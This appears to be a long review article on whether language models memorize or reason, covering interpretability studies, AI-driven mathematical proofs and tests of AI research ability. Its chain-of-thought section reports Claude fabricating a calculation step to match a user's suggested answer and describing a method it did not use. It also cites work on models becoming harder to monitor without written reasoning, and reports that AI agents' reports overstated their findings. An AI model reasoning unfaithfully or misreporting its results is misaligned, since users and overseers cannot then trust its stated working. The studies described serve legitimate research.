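A model trained many times on the same worked solutions might memorize them instead of learning the method, and a test at the end of training may not reveal this. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, September 2026) compared three ways of training an adapter for Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions. The "drilled" model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. The "once-trained" model trained on 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each. The "fresh-solution" model trained on the same 579 problems as often as the drilled one, but with a new solution almost every time.

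Sheikh then continued training each adapter on something other than mathematics. The table gives accuracy on held-out competition problems.

| Model | After solution training (%) | After an epoch of everyday instructions (%) | After a harsher dose of instructions (%) | After puzzles with bare answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
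| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The three models were almost equal at first, but only the drilled one lost much accuracy later. The fresh-solution model was trained on the same few problems without this loss, so the loss came from repeating the same texts. The effect recurred in two more runs and in a model with 35 billion weights, but its size varied a lot, with the drilled model's extra loss in the harsher instruction test ranging from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

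The base model could already solve 94.7% of the test problems before any of this training, so the experiment tests how well an existing skill survives rather than how a model acquires one. The drilled model's loss of accuracy doesn't prove that it had only memorized. Five more updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the skill was still there. When Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the model's main weights and trained a new adapter, the epoch of everyday instructions did no harm. On an artificial skill that the base model lacked, repetition mainly slowed learning, and the fresh-solution model lost the most afterwards. How much accuracy a model loses in later training is therefore a poor general test of whether it has memorized.

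### From small models to frontier ones

A positive result with a small model shows that a kind of learning is possible. If a network of 100 million weights can learn to work out which quantities a problem depends on, neither the network design nor next-word prediction rules that out for a larger one. But a larger model may not have learned it the same way. It can store many more templates, and its training text is far less orderly than a generator's output. Ye and colleagues decline to apply their findings directly to models like GPT-4.

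Negative results transfer less well to frontier models. OMEGA trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems per experiment, and later groups got much better results on combined skills by changing what the models trained on. Frontier models train on far more varied problems, many of which already require several methods at once. OMEGA's finding on new methods has been challenged less, because most of the later experiments studied joining or compressing known steps, but it is still a result about one small model family from 2025.

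The artificial tasks also simplify some things: the rules are complete, the training data includes every needed skill, and a program can check each answer. If a model fails a task that needs two of these skills, it has clearly failed to combine them. A frontier model that fails such a task might lack one of the skills, and one that succeeds might have seen the combination before.

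## Evidence from inside the network

Two different computations inside a language model can produce the same answer. To help tell them apart, researchers can estimate which training documents influenced the answer, read partial results out of the network, or switch off a component and see which answers change.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. These numbers and the outputs of neurons, the small units inside each layer, are the model's activations. Finding a partial result in the activations shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

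### Tracing an answer to its training documents

The surest way to measure how much a document contributed to an answer would be to remove it, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result without retraining. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, the estimated influence of a document x is

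−∇(log p)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇L(x) describes how that error depends on each weight. H describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(x) by −H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training. The first term converts that movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer, so a positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

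Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

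| Model size (weights) | Factual answer found (%) | Mathematical answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion | 30 | 0 |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. The arithmetic questions were calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7. For 13 of the 20, the 5 million documents did contain the results of individual steps, but the researchers found them in less influential documents.

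The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method instead. For questions asking for the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or program for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents.

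This is good evidence against instance memorization on these questions. But a model can learn a solution template for slopes from a document that explains how to calculate one, so the study does not show that either model built a problem model.

The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside it might contain the exact answers. They think this is unlikely, since a model should not need rare documents to subtract small numbers. Experiments that control the training data provide some support. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on text generated by simple algorithms improves particular algorithmic skills, and that which skills improve depends on the kind of text.

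### One sum inside a model

Influence functions do not show how a model uses what it has learned. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and three other models do short calculations such as 226 − 68. Llama reads each number as a single token and has to produce the answer, 158, as a single token, so it cannot write out intermediate steps.

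The researchers first used activation patching to find which components of the network the model relies on for arithmetic. They ran the model on one calculation, such as 21 + 17, and saved its activations. They then ran it on another, 226 − 68, and replaced the activations of one component at a time with the saved ones. If a replacement made 158 much less likely, or 38 much more likely, they counted that component as important. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic.

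Within those components, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers did most of the computation for each operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, for example, and others might respond when the first number is even. Each active neuron makes some answers a little more likely, directly or through later neurons, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

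To test this account, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on calculations that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on calculations that did not fit. The remaining accuracy would be explained if several patterns support each answer. Disabling neurons from several patterns that applied to the same calculation reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from patterns that did not apply.

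Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced another way to follow a calculation. The method replaces the parts of a model that are hard to interpret with an approximation built from simpler units called features, then maps which features activate which others. When Anthropic researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, they found that the model reached 95 by combining the results of two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5.

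Neither Llama nor Claude used a lookup table of whole sums. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers, including 0, and get 1,000 or less. Llama's 3,200 most important neurons for addition are too few to store each sum in its own neuron, and most of them respond to patterns that many sums share. Claude does seem to have memorized the sums of single digits, as most people have.

The models didn't use the school algorithm either. A child adding 36 and 59 writes down 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1. Claude estimated the size of the sum without first computing the carry from the final digits.

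These mechanisms are not clearly templates or problem models. The patterns are learned and reusable, but they do not form one procedure with slots to fill. They can also work outside ordinary sums. Anthropic researchers found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is recombination on a very small scale, because the model used familiar arithmetic in a text with no plus sign.

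A transformer can also learn a dependable algorithm. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers and verified its entire method, including rare cases. The network design therefore doesn't make the bag of heuristics unavoidable. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models that read numbers one digit at a time might use a different method. A model that writes out its working can also follow the school algorithm, even if it uses heuristics for each small step.

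### Memorized errors and correct sums

A model can both recall and calculate while producing a single answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition, using random wrong answers for 5% of the training problems. For example, they gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473. The correct sum is 5485, so a model could answer 7143 only by memorizing it.

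Early in training, the model gave the correct sums for these problems, even though it was trained only on wrong answers to them. It later switched to those wrong answers, while still solving new problems correctly. To see whether it had stopped calculating the correct sums, the researchers applied its final output step to the activations of earlier layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at a given layer.

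One layer before the end, the first digit matched the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorized answer about 10% of the time. Always guessing the most common first digit would match the correct sum only about 22% of the time. By the final layer, the memorized answer had almost completely replaced the correct one.

A second task required two facts. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. When Du and colleagues erased the information about the mentor from the activations, both correct answers and memorized wrong answers became less likely, though the effect on the wrong answers was smaller. The model had apparently been using Drew to retrieve the wrong name, even though a memorized answer doesn't require identifying him.

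In the addition model, the stored errors looked like exceptions to a general method. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the model had memorized 6108, and for that problem the neuron's activation dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the neurons' activations from before memorization sharply weakened the model's recall of the errors but hardly affected ordinary addition.

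A model that recites an answer may therefore still have calculated the right one. Something similar could happen when a model gives the old answer to an edited riddle, but results from networks with four to eight layers are not enough to infer that it does. The answers in contaminated benchmarks are also usually correct, so what a model memorizes from them does not conflict with what it calculates.

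### Searching for a switch

If recall and reasoning used separate machinery, researchers could measure which one was active. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a signal in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over questions that call for reasoning, then subtracted the average over questions that call for memory:

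r = mean activation (reasoning) − mean activation (memory).

Hong and colleagues took some of these questions from existing tests of mathematics and facts, and had GPT-4o sort the rest. Adding a multiple of r to the activations pushes the model towards its usual state on reasoning questions, and subtracting it pushes the model towards its usual state on memory questions. Pushing towards reasoning raised scores on GSM8K by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. Pushing towards memory lowered scores more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, than on GSM8K. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory to answer it.

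Those results fit instance memorization, but they can't show whether a model recalls a template or builds a problem model, because a template also works when the numbers change. It is also unclear what the direction represents. It worked across subjects, languages and question formats, so it is not just a marker for mathematics. But GPT-4o rated the questions rather than how the models processed them, and a question about a capital city differs from a sum in many ways besides how a model answers it.

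One of the supporting tests is weaker than it seems. Hong and colleagues selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose activations did not match GPT-4o's rating. After they moved the activations to the other side, accuracy rose from 0 to 21%. Because accuracy started at 0, any disturbance could raise it but not lower it. Random pushes of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

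A later study of idioms, *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), used the same technique and found that pushing a model towards memory often helped slightly more than pushing it towards reasoning. It concluded that the two are "not cleanly separable".

Merullo and colleagues removed parts of the weights instead. Their method relies on curvature, which is how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change slightly in a particular direction. Directions that many texts depend on have noticeable curvature on average. A direction that serves one memorized passage matters a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for others, so its average curvature is low. In one layer of OLMo-2, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the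 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

When the researchers removed the low-curvature directions, the model recited much less of its training data. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Its ability to answer questions from a supplied text held up, as did its logical reasoning, which improved in some cases. The damage to arithmetic fits the bag of heuristics, in which each neuron handles a narrow range of cases. The logical reasoning results suggest that those tasks use widely shared weights, but a solution template that applies to thousands of problems would use them too.

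### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can make excellent predictions without representing the underlying rules. Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this difference, called an inductive-bias probe. Researchers train a model a little further on new tasks and examine how it extends what it has learned, rather than looking at its activations as the other methods in this section do.

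In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The experimenters assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a small number of move sequences, each paired with the label of the board it leads to. They then test the model on other sequences, and repeat the process with new labels. A model that keeps track of the board should give two sequences the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and should often give them different labels when the boards differ.

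A transformer trained on Othello games gave matching labels to move sequences that led to the same board 70.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an untrained network. It was worse than the untrained network at telling different boards apart. But it had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its training required. About 90% of its top predictions in ordinary play were legal. Further tests suggested that it tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves.

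For the physics test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

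The comparison is somewhat unfair because the force depends on the planets' masses, which the transformer had little chance to learn from the orbits. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. But the distance to the sun was easy to work out from the positions, so a model using Newton's law should at least have predicted that the force weakens with distance in a regular way.

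This network was trained only on orbits, so the result is weak evidence about language models that have read physics textbooks. It does show that a network can perform one task with near-perfect accuracy using a representation that is of little use for a closely related task.

### What a model writes about its own working

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than tracing its circuits, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the researchers had traced its circuits and found that it used two parallel paths instead.

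A model can also derive its written steps from the answer. In another test, the user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the suggestion and gave 0.8 as the cosine, since 5 × 0.8 is 4. In its written working, Claude presented this as an ordinary step in the calculation.

A wrong step also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had GPT-4 decode words whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13, which turns "cat" into "png", is by far the most common version online. When the decoded text was a likely one, GPT-4 reached the right answer after incorrect written steps in 55% of cases with a shift of 13, but only 34% with a shift of 4. The study suggests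 that GPT-4 had a second, memorized route from the coded word to the answer, which it could use when the written steps were wrong.

Newer models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute tested how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take the student about 6 minutes.

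This test cannot tell whether a model that answers without written steps used a template, a problem model or a remembered solution. It does mean that a strong model needs to write out its steps for fewer problems. Written steps are still useful for checking whether a solution is valid, and a model may still need them to store partial results on long problems. But they are weak evidence of how the model found the solution, especially if it could have solved the problem without them.

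### Larger models and harder problems

Most of the detailed circuit studies cover small models or tasks that take a single step. The Anthropic researchers studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they could not satisfactorily explain how it handled many of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are those where the method worked. Their maps also describe an approximation of the model, so they had to check important links by changing activations in the model itself.

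A 2026 competition tests whether such methods can yield general findings about harder reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them previously unpublished. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem. They must predict from the model's behaviour and activations whether it will fail on most of the altered versions.

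The organizers tried two simple classifiers on a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first classifier read the model's activations at the end of the problem and reached an accuracy of up to 58%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so its result is barely distinguishable from chance. The second used signs of the model's confidence during its chain of thought and reached up to 69%, with a margin of about 10 points. That result is more promising, but a model may be less confident simply because a problem is hard.

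The altered versions come from putting new values into a worked solution, so most of them should be simple perturbations. Even a perfect entry therefore could not distinguish a reliable template from a problem model. The same competition with hard perturbations would come closer to distinguishing them, because entrants would have to predict from the activations whether a model would detect that its usual method no longer worked.

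## Unsolved research problems as a test

If nobody has solved a problem, its answer is not in the training data, so a model that solves it cannot be recalling the answer. Unsolved problems also let researchers test the largest models, which they can rarely inspect internally or retrain. But a new solution may still follow a known pattern, because an open problem can be similar enough to a solved one that the same method works with new details. Researchers also have to make sure that the problem was unsolved.

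### Solutions already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, keeps a list of them online. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on the list. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. He had listed the problems as "open" only because he did not know of a solution.

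Finding these solutions may have taken GPT-5 some skill, even though it did not derive them, because a paper can settle a question without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms. *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026) describes such a search. Pixton, a mathematician, suspected that every connected network had a natural vector space whose dimension equals the number of ways to link all the network's points without a loop. That is hard to look up by keyword, but a language model quickly got very close to what Pixton wanted. A search like this requires recognizing the same mathematical structure in different words, but someone else has already written the proof.

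By August 2026, a language model had disproved a famous Erdős conjecture that was still open. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the four corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the highest possible count grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements where the count grows faster than he conjectured.

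Specialists had worked on this conjecture for decades, so they would almost certainly have known about a published disproof. A published solution to an obscure problem could more easily go unnoticed. Obscure problems are also more likely to be solvable by a standard method that nobody has bothered to try, so we may learn less about a model from a long list of solved minor problems than from one famous one.

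### Gowers on examples and proofs

In August 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved were solved by finding an example or counterexample. Besides the unit distance conjecture, he mentioned the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed, and two problems from a set of ten that OpenAI had just announced. One was to construct a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. The other concerned the growth of multicolour Ramsey numbers.

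The Ramsey problem is the easiest to picture. Every pair of n points is joined by a line, and each line gets one of k colours. The goal is to find the largest n for which the lines can be coloured without making a triangle whose three sides match. Repeatedly splitting the points in half and using a new colour for the lines across each split works for 2ᵏ points. Five points need only two colours, one for the sides of a pentagon and one for its diagonals, and repeating that pattern works for 5^(k/2) points. With ten colours, these constructions work for 1,024 and 3,125 points. OpenAI's model showed that the largest possible n eventually outgrows cᵏ for every fixed number c.

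Gowers had once worked on this problem and looked for the kind of construction that turned out to exist. The construction was therefore an example of something Gowers weakly expected, but a counterexample for people who had believed that every group was sofic. Gowers doubts that many experts believed this.

The logical form of a statement does not settle what counts as an example either. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved a theorem about sums of primes, and in 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that some geometric spaces are very far apart. Written out, the two results look much alike:

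- There is a number N such that every odd n ≥ N has primes p₁, p₂ and p₃ with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n.
- There is a number c > 0 such that every n has n-dimensional spaces X and Y with d(X, Y) ≥ cn.

Mathematicians nevertheless regard Vinogradov's result as a general theorem and Gluskin's as an example. Vinogradov's whole difficulty was finding primes that add up to exactly n. Gluskin could easily get spaces of any dimension and only had to make them far apart, which he did by choosing them at random. Mathematicians also search for suitable objects while proving general theorems, such as an intermediate property that follows from what they know and implies what they want to prove. Gowers therefore thinks language models probably have no special talent for existence statements.

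Gowers suggests that the models' successes come from two other strengths. They know a vast amount of mathematics, and they work fast enough to fail many times before succeeding. Several ways of finding an example suit these strengths, such as testing a stock of standard objects or choosing an object at random. Other ways depend more on judgement. A mathematician may start with a guess that fails, work out why and make a better guess. This only works if the mathematician can tell whether the guesses are getting closer.

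Experts' reactions fit this explanation. According to Gowers, people are often amazed that a model has solved a problem, then look more closely and see that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert with a small hint could have found it quite easily.

People may still have an advantage in searches that run many steps deep. If each step of a proof offers ten options, there are a million possible routes after six steps, which a computer can explore, but a trillion after twelve. A solver who can reject seven of the ten options at every step has only about 530,000 twelve-step routes to try. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" and had the impression that GPT-5.6 Pro did not fully have it yet. The model often proposed approaches that looked less promising on reflection, or reduced a question to a narrower one several times in a row without obvious progress.

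It is not obvious how models would get better at judging when to give up on an idea, because published proofs leave out the abandoned attempts. A fast solver with wide knowledge also has less need to give up on bad ideas early. But Gowers does not rule out that models will learn this judgement from ordinary training, and he expects them to catch up quite soon.

### A method as surprising as the cap-set proof

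These explanations are hard to test because an idea that seems deep may already be in the training data. A model might have thought hard about a problem, or it might have adapted a similar argument by a human mathematician. Gowers suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the mathematical literature.

Gowers also proposes that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would settle the matter. The card game SET gives a simple version of that problem. Each of its 81 cards has four attributes with three possible values each, and three cards form a set if every attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can lie on the table without containing a set. The cap-set problem is to find how this maximum grows with n for a deck of 3ⁿ cards with n attributes.

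Before 2016, the best upper bounds were only slightly below 3ⁿ. The new proof lowered the bound to roughly 2.756ⁿ, using a method unlike anything Gowers had considered. Other mathematicians quickly began looking for other uses of the method.

This is a good standard, but it does not require every part of a proof to be new. The cap-set proof relied on counting polynomials, a technique that had already solved other problems in combinatorics. The surprise was how well it worked on this one. Even human work that Gowers ranks among the most original thus partly recombined known techniques, so a machine-made proof should not fail the test just because specialists recognize the techniques it uses. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that whenever such a proof appears, people will argue over whether the method was in the training data.

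Famous successes also don't show how often models fail. Pixton writes that models rarely succeed on problems that mathematicians have reason to think are hard. They seem to have more trouble with open-ended questions, such as finding a good formula, than with proving or disproving a given statement. In one case, Pixton suggested an approach and a model produced a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation that Pixton had missed, but the other three rested on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. Pixton spent days trying to repair those steps, then replaced them with a better argument.

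### The Riemann hypothesis

Gowers had pointed out that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would produce a flood of results because they are so fast. In October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results at once. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a general theorem rather than a counterexample.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. The places where it equals zero determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their average distribution. The hypothesis is that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, have a real part of 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only requires their real parts to stay below some fixed number less than 1.

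The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". By this account, the proof recombines known ideas in a way that had eluded the specialists who knew them best. A problem's reputation for needing a new concept is therefore a poor guide to whether recombination can solve it.

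In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead refers to the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's October papers. He is making a general point about the value of understanding all 372 of them, not giving a specialist's verdict on any one proof. The two descriptions are compatible, because a new idea can be a way of connecting old ones.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organizations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day and that other mathematicians ran the checks independently.

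*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate concerns certain sums over the primes up to x, after subtracting their expected size. For any small number ε, the proof shows that a combination of these sums stays below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout ranges that run from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would conflict with this ceiling, so no such zero exists. The zeta function also has a symmetry that pairs any zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, which means that all the zeros in question must lie exactly at 1/2.

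The hard part is proving the ceiling, which the new proof does by adapting an older idea from Sergei Stepanov. He proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His method builds a function that vanishes many times over at each solution of an equation, which limits how many solutions there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over. The new proof gets a similar effect by chaining about √x theta lifts, which are standard operations for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to a million, that takes about a thousand lifts.

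Claude suggested the length of the chain. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument are both familiar tools, but a chain that grows with the problem hardly fits a slot in an existing template. Its length looks more like a choice based on what this problem needed. However, Alpöge had seen the analogy with Stepanov's argument in a simpler setting and guided the work towards a situation where it might apply, before Claude took over more of the reasoning near the end. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together, and it is hard to say how much of the judgement Gowers describes came from each.

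Specialists' first impressions also suggest that the proof draws heavily on existing mathematics. On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other fields. He based this on a very early reading and expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof.

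They have since made the proof much shorter. The original was more than 200 times as long as a 76,000-line version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed. The original length is therefore a bad measure of how much thought the proof needed. In early December, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) presented a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's explanation and another mathematician's simplification. But it does not derive the bound on the arithmetic part, where most of the difficulty lies and where a new idea would most likely be.

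A similar burst of activity followed the cap-set proof in 2016, when people were finding out what else the new method could do. Much of the early work on the Riemann proof has instead gone into making it readable. If mathematicians can use long chains of theta lifts to solve unrelated problems, that would be better evidence of a new method than the fame of the original problem.

The proof weakens another explanation for the earlier successes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that people could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That was harder to believe of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had often named it in advance as the problem to watch. This point about selection is fair, but it has little bearing on whether the method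 was new.

### Expected routes and missing credit

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who studies fluids, used AI heavily in another November result. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow, a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, even with no outside force acting on it. They numerically built an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao writes that experts had thought this strategy might work.

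Here the general plan already existed, and the hard part was finding a suitable flow and controlling the errors precisely enough. An earlier result followed a similar course. Buckmaster and Alpöge had announced in September that a fluid without viscosity can also break down if an outside force acts on it. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), the mathematician Nestor Guillen reports that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen regards that credit as support for his view that mathematicians should take communal pride when a model produces a new idea.

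It is harder to trace where the ideas in a proof came from when the proof does not properly credit earlier work. An example is OpenAI's AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a famous prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, remained open. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts to review. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) state that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction rests.

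A reader who did not know that work would give the model too much credit for originality, which is the difficulty Gowers had warned about. Although the final step depended on earlier work, it was not trivial, since nobody had completed the construction before. Measuring how much a model added requires knowing where the human work stopped, and in this case it took a committee of experts to establish that.

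The committee also had to check that the theorem matched the problem. A computer could confirm that OpenAI's proof was valid, but the formal statement was initially a bit too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The initial weakness is relevant because a model of a problem must represent the goal accurately, but it is less clear whether the language model or the people who prepared the submission introduced it.

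The newest of these results is also a counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, with no cutting or gluing, can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed spaces that can be matched to the sphere continuously but not smoothly.

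Topologists had studied possible counterexamples for decades, so this result may be closer to what Gowers would call an example that many people half expected. Specialists have had little time to judge how new the construction is, because the papers are dated December 4, 2026. The result fits the pattern that Gowers saw in August, but the two Riemann proofs do not, so the pattern no longer describes what AI can do in mathematics. The explanation for the pattern has held up better, because wide knowledge and a great many attempts could produce theorems too. Most specialists who have commented on these proofs describe known ideas in new combinations or routes that people had already proposed.

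### Withholding a known answer

Researchers can also use a problem that people have solved recently, if the model has not seen the solution. They then know that the problem has a solution and can compare the model's work with it. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with a recent method for training AI models in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It measured how much the human-designed method improved results and what share of that gain a model could achieve with its own method. For example, if the human method raised a score by 10 points, a model whose method raised it by 1.5 points would get 15%.

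GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their reports also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are not evidence that they could have invented it. They still did not fully solve the task. A solver who remembers the idea still has to fill in many details to make it work.

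In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers that had not yet been published. Agents are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

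This design almost completely rules out instance memorization, but two papers are a very small sample. A researcher who has spent months on one approach may also undervalue a different one. Poor results also do not prove that the agents were using templates, since they might have understood the problem but chosen uninformative experiments. The contrast with mathematics may arise partly because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, while in open-ended research the model has to judge for itself whether a result means anything.

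Forecasting gives a less direct test, because a model only has to predict what scientists will do. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Some were multiple-choice questions about which approach would work. Others required the model to predict whether an advance would happen, propose a method, or predict a date. The table covers advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

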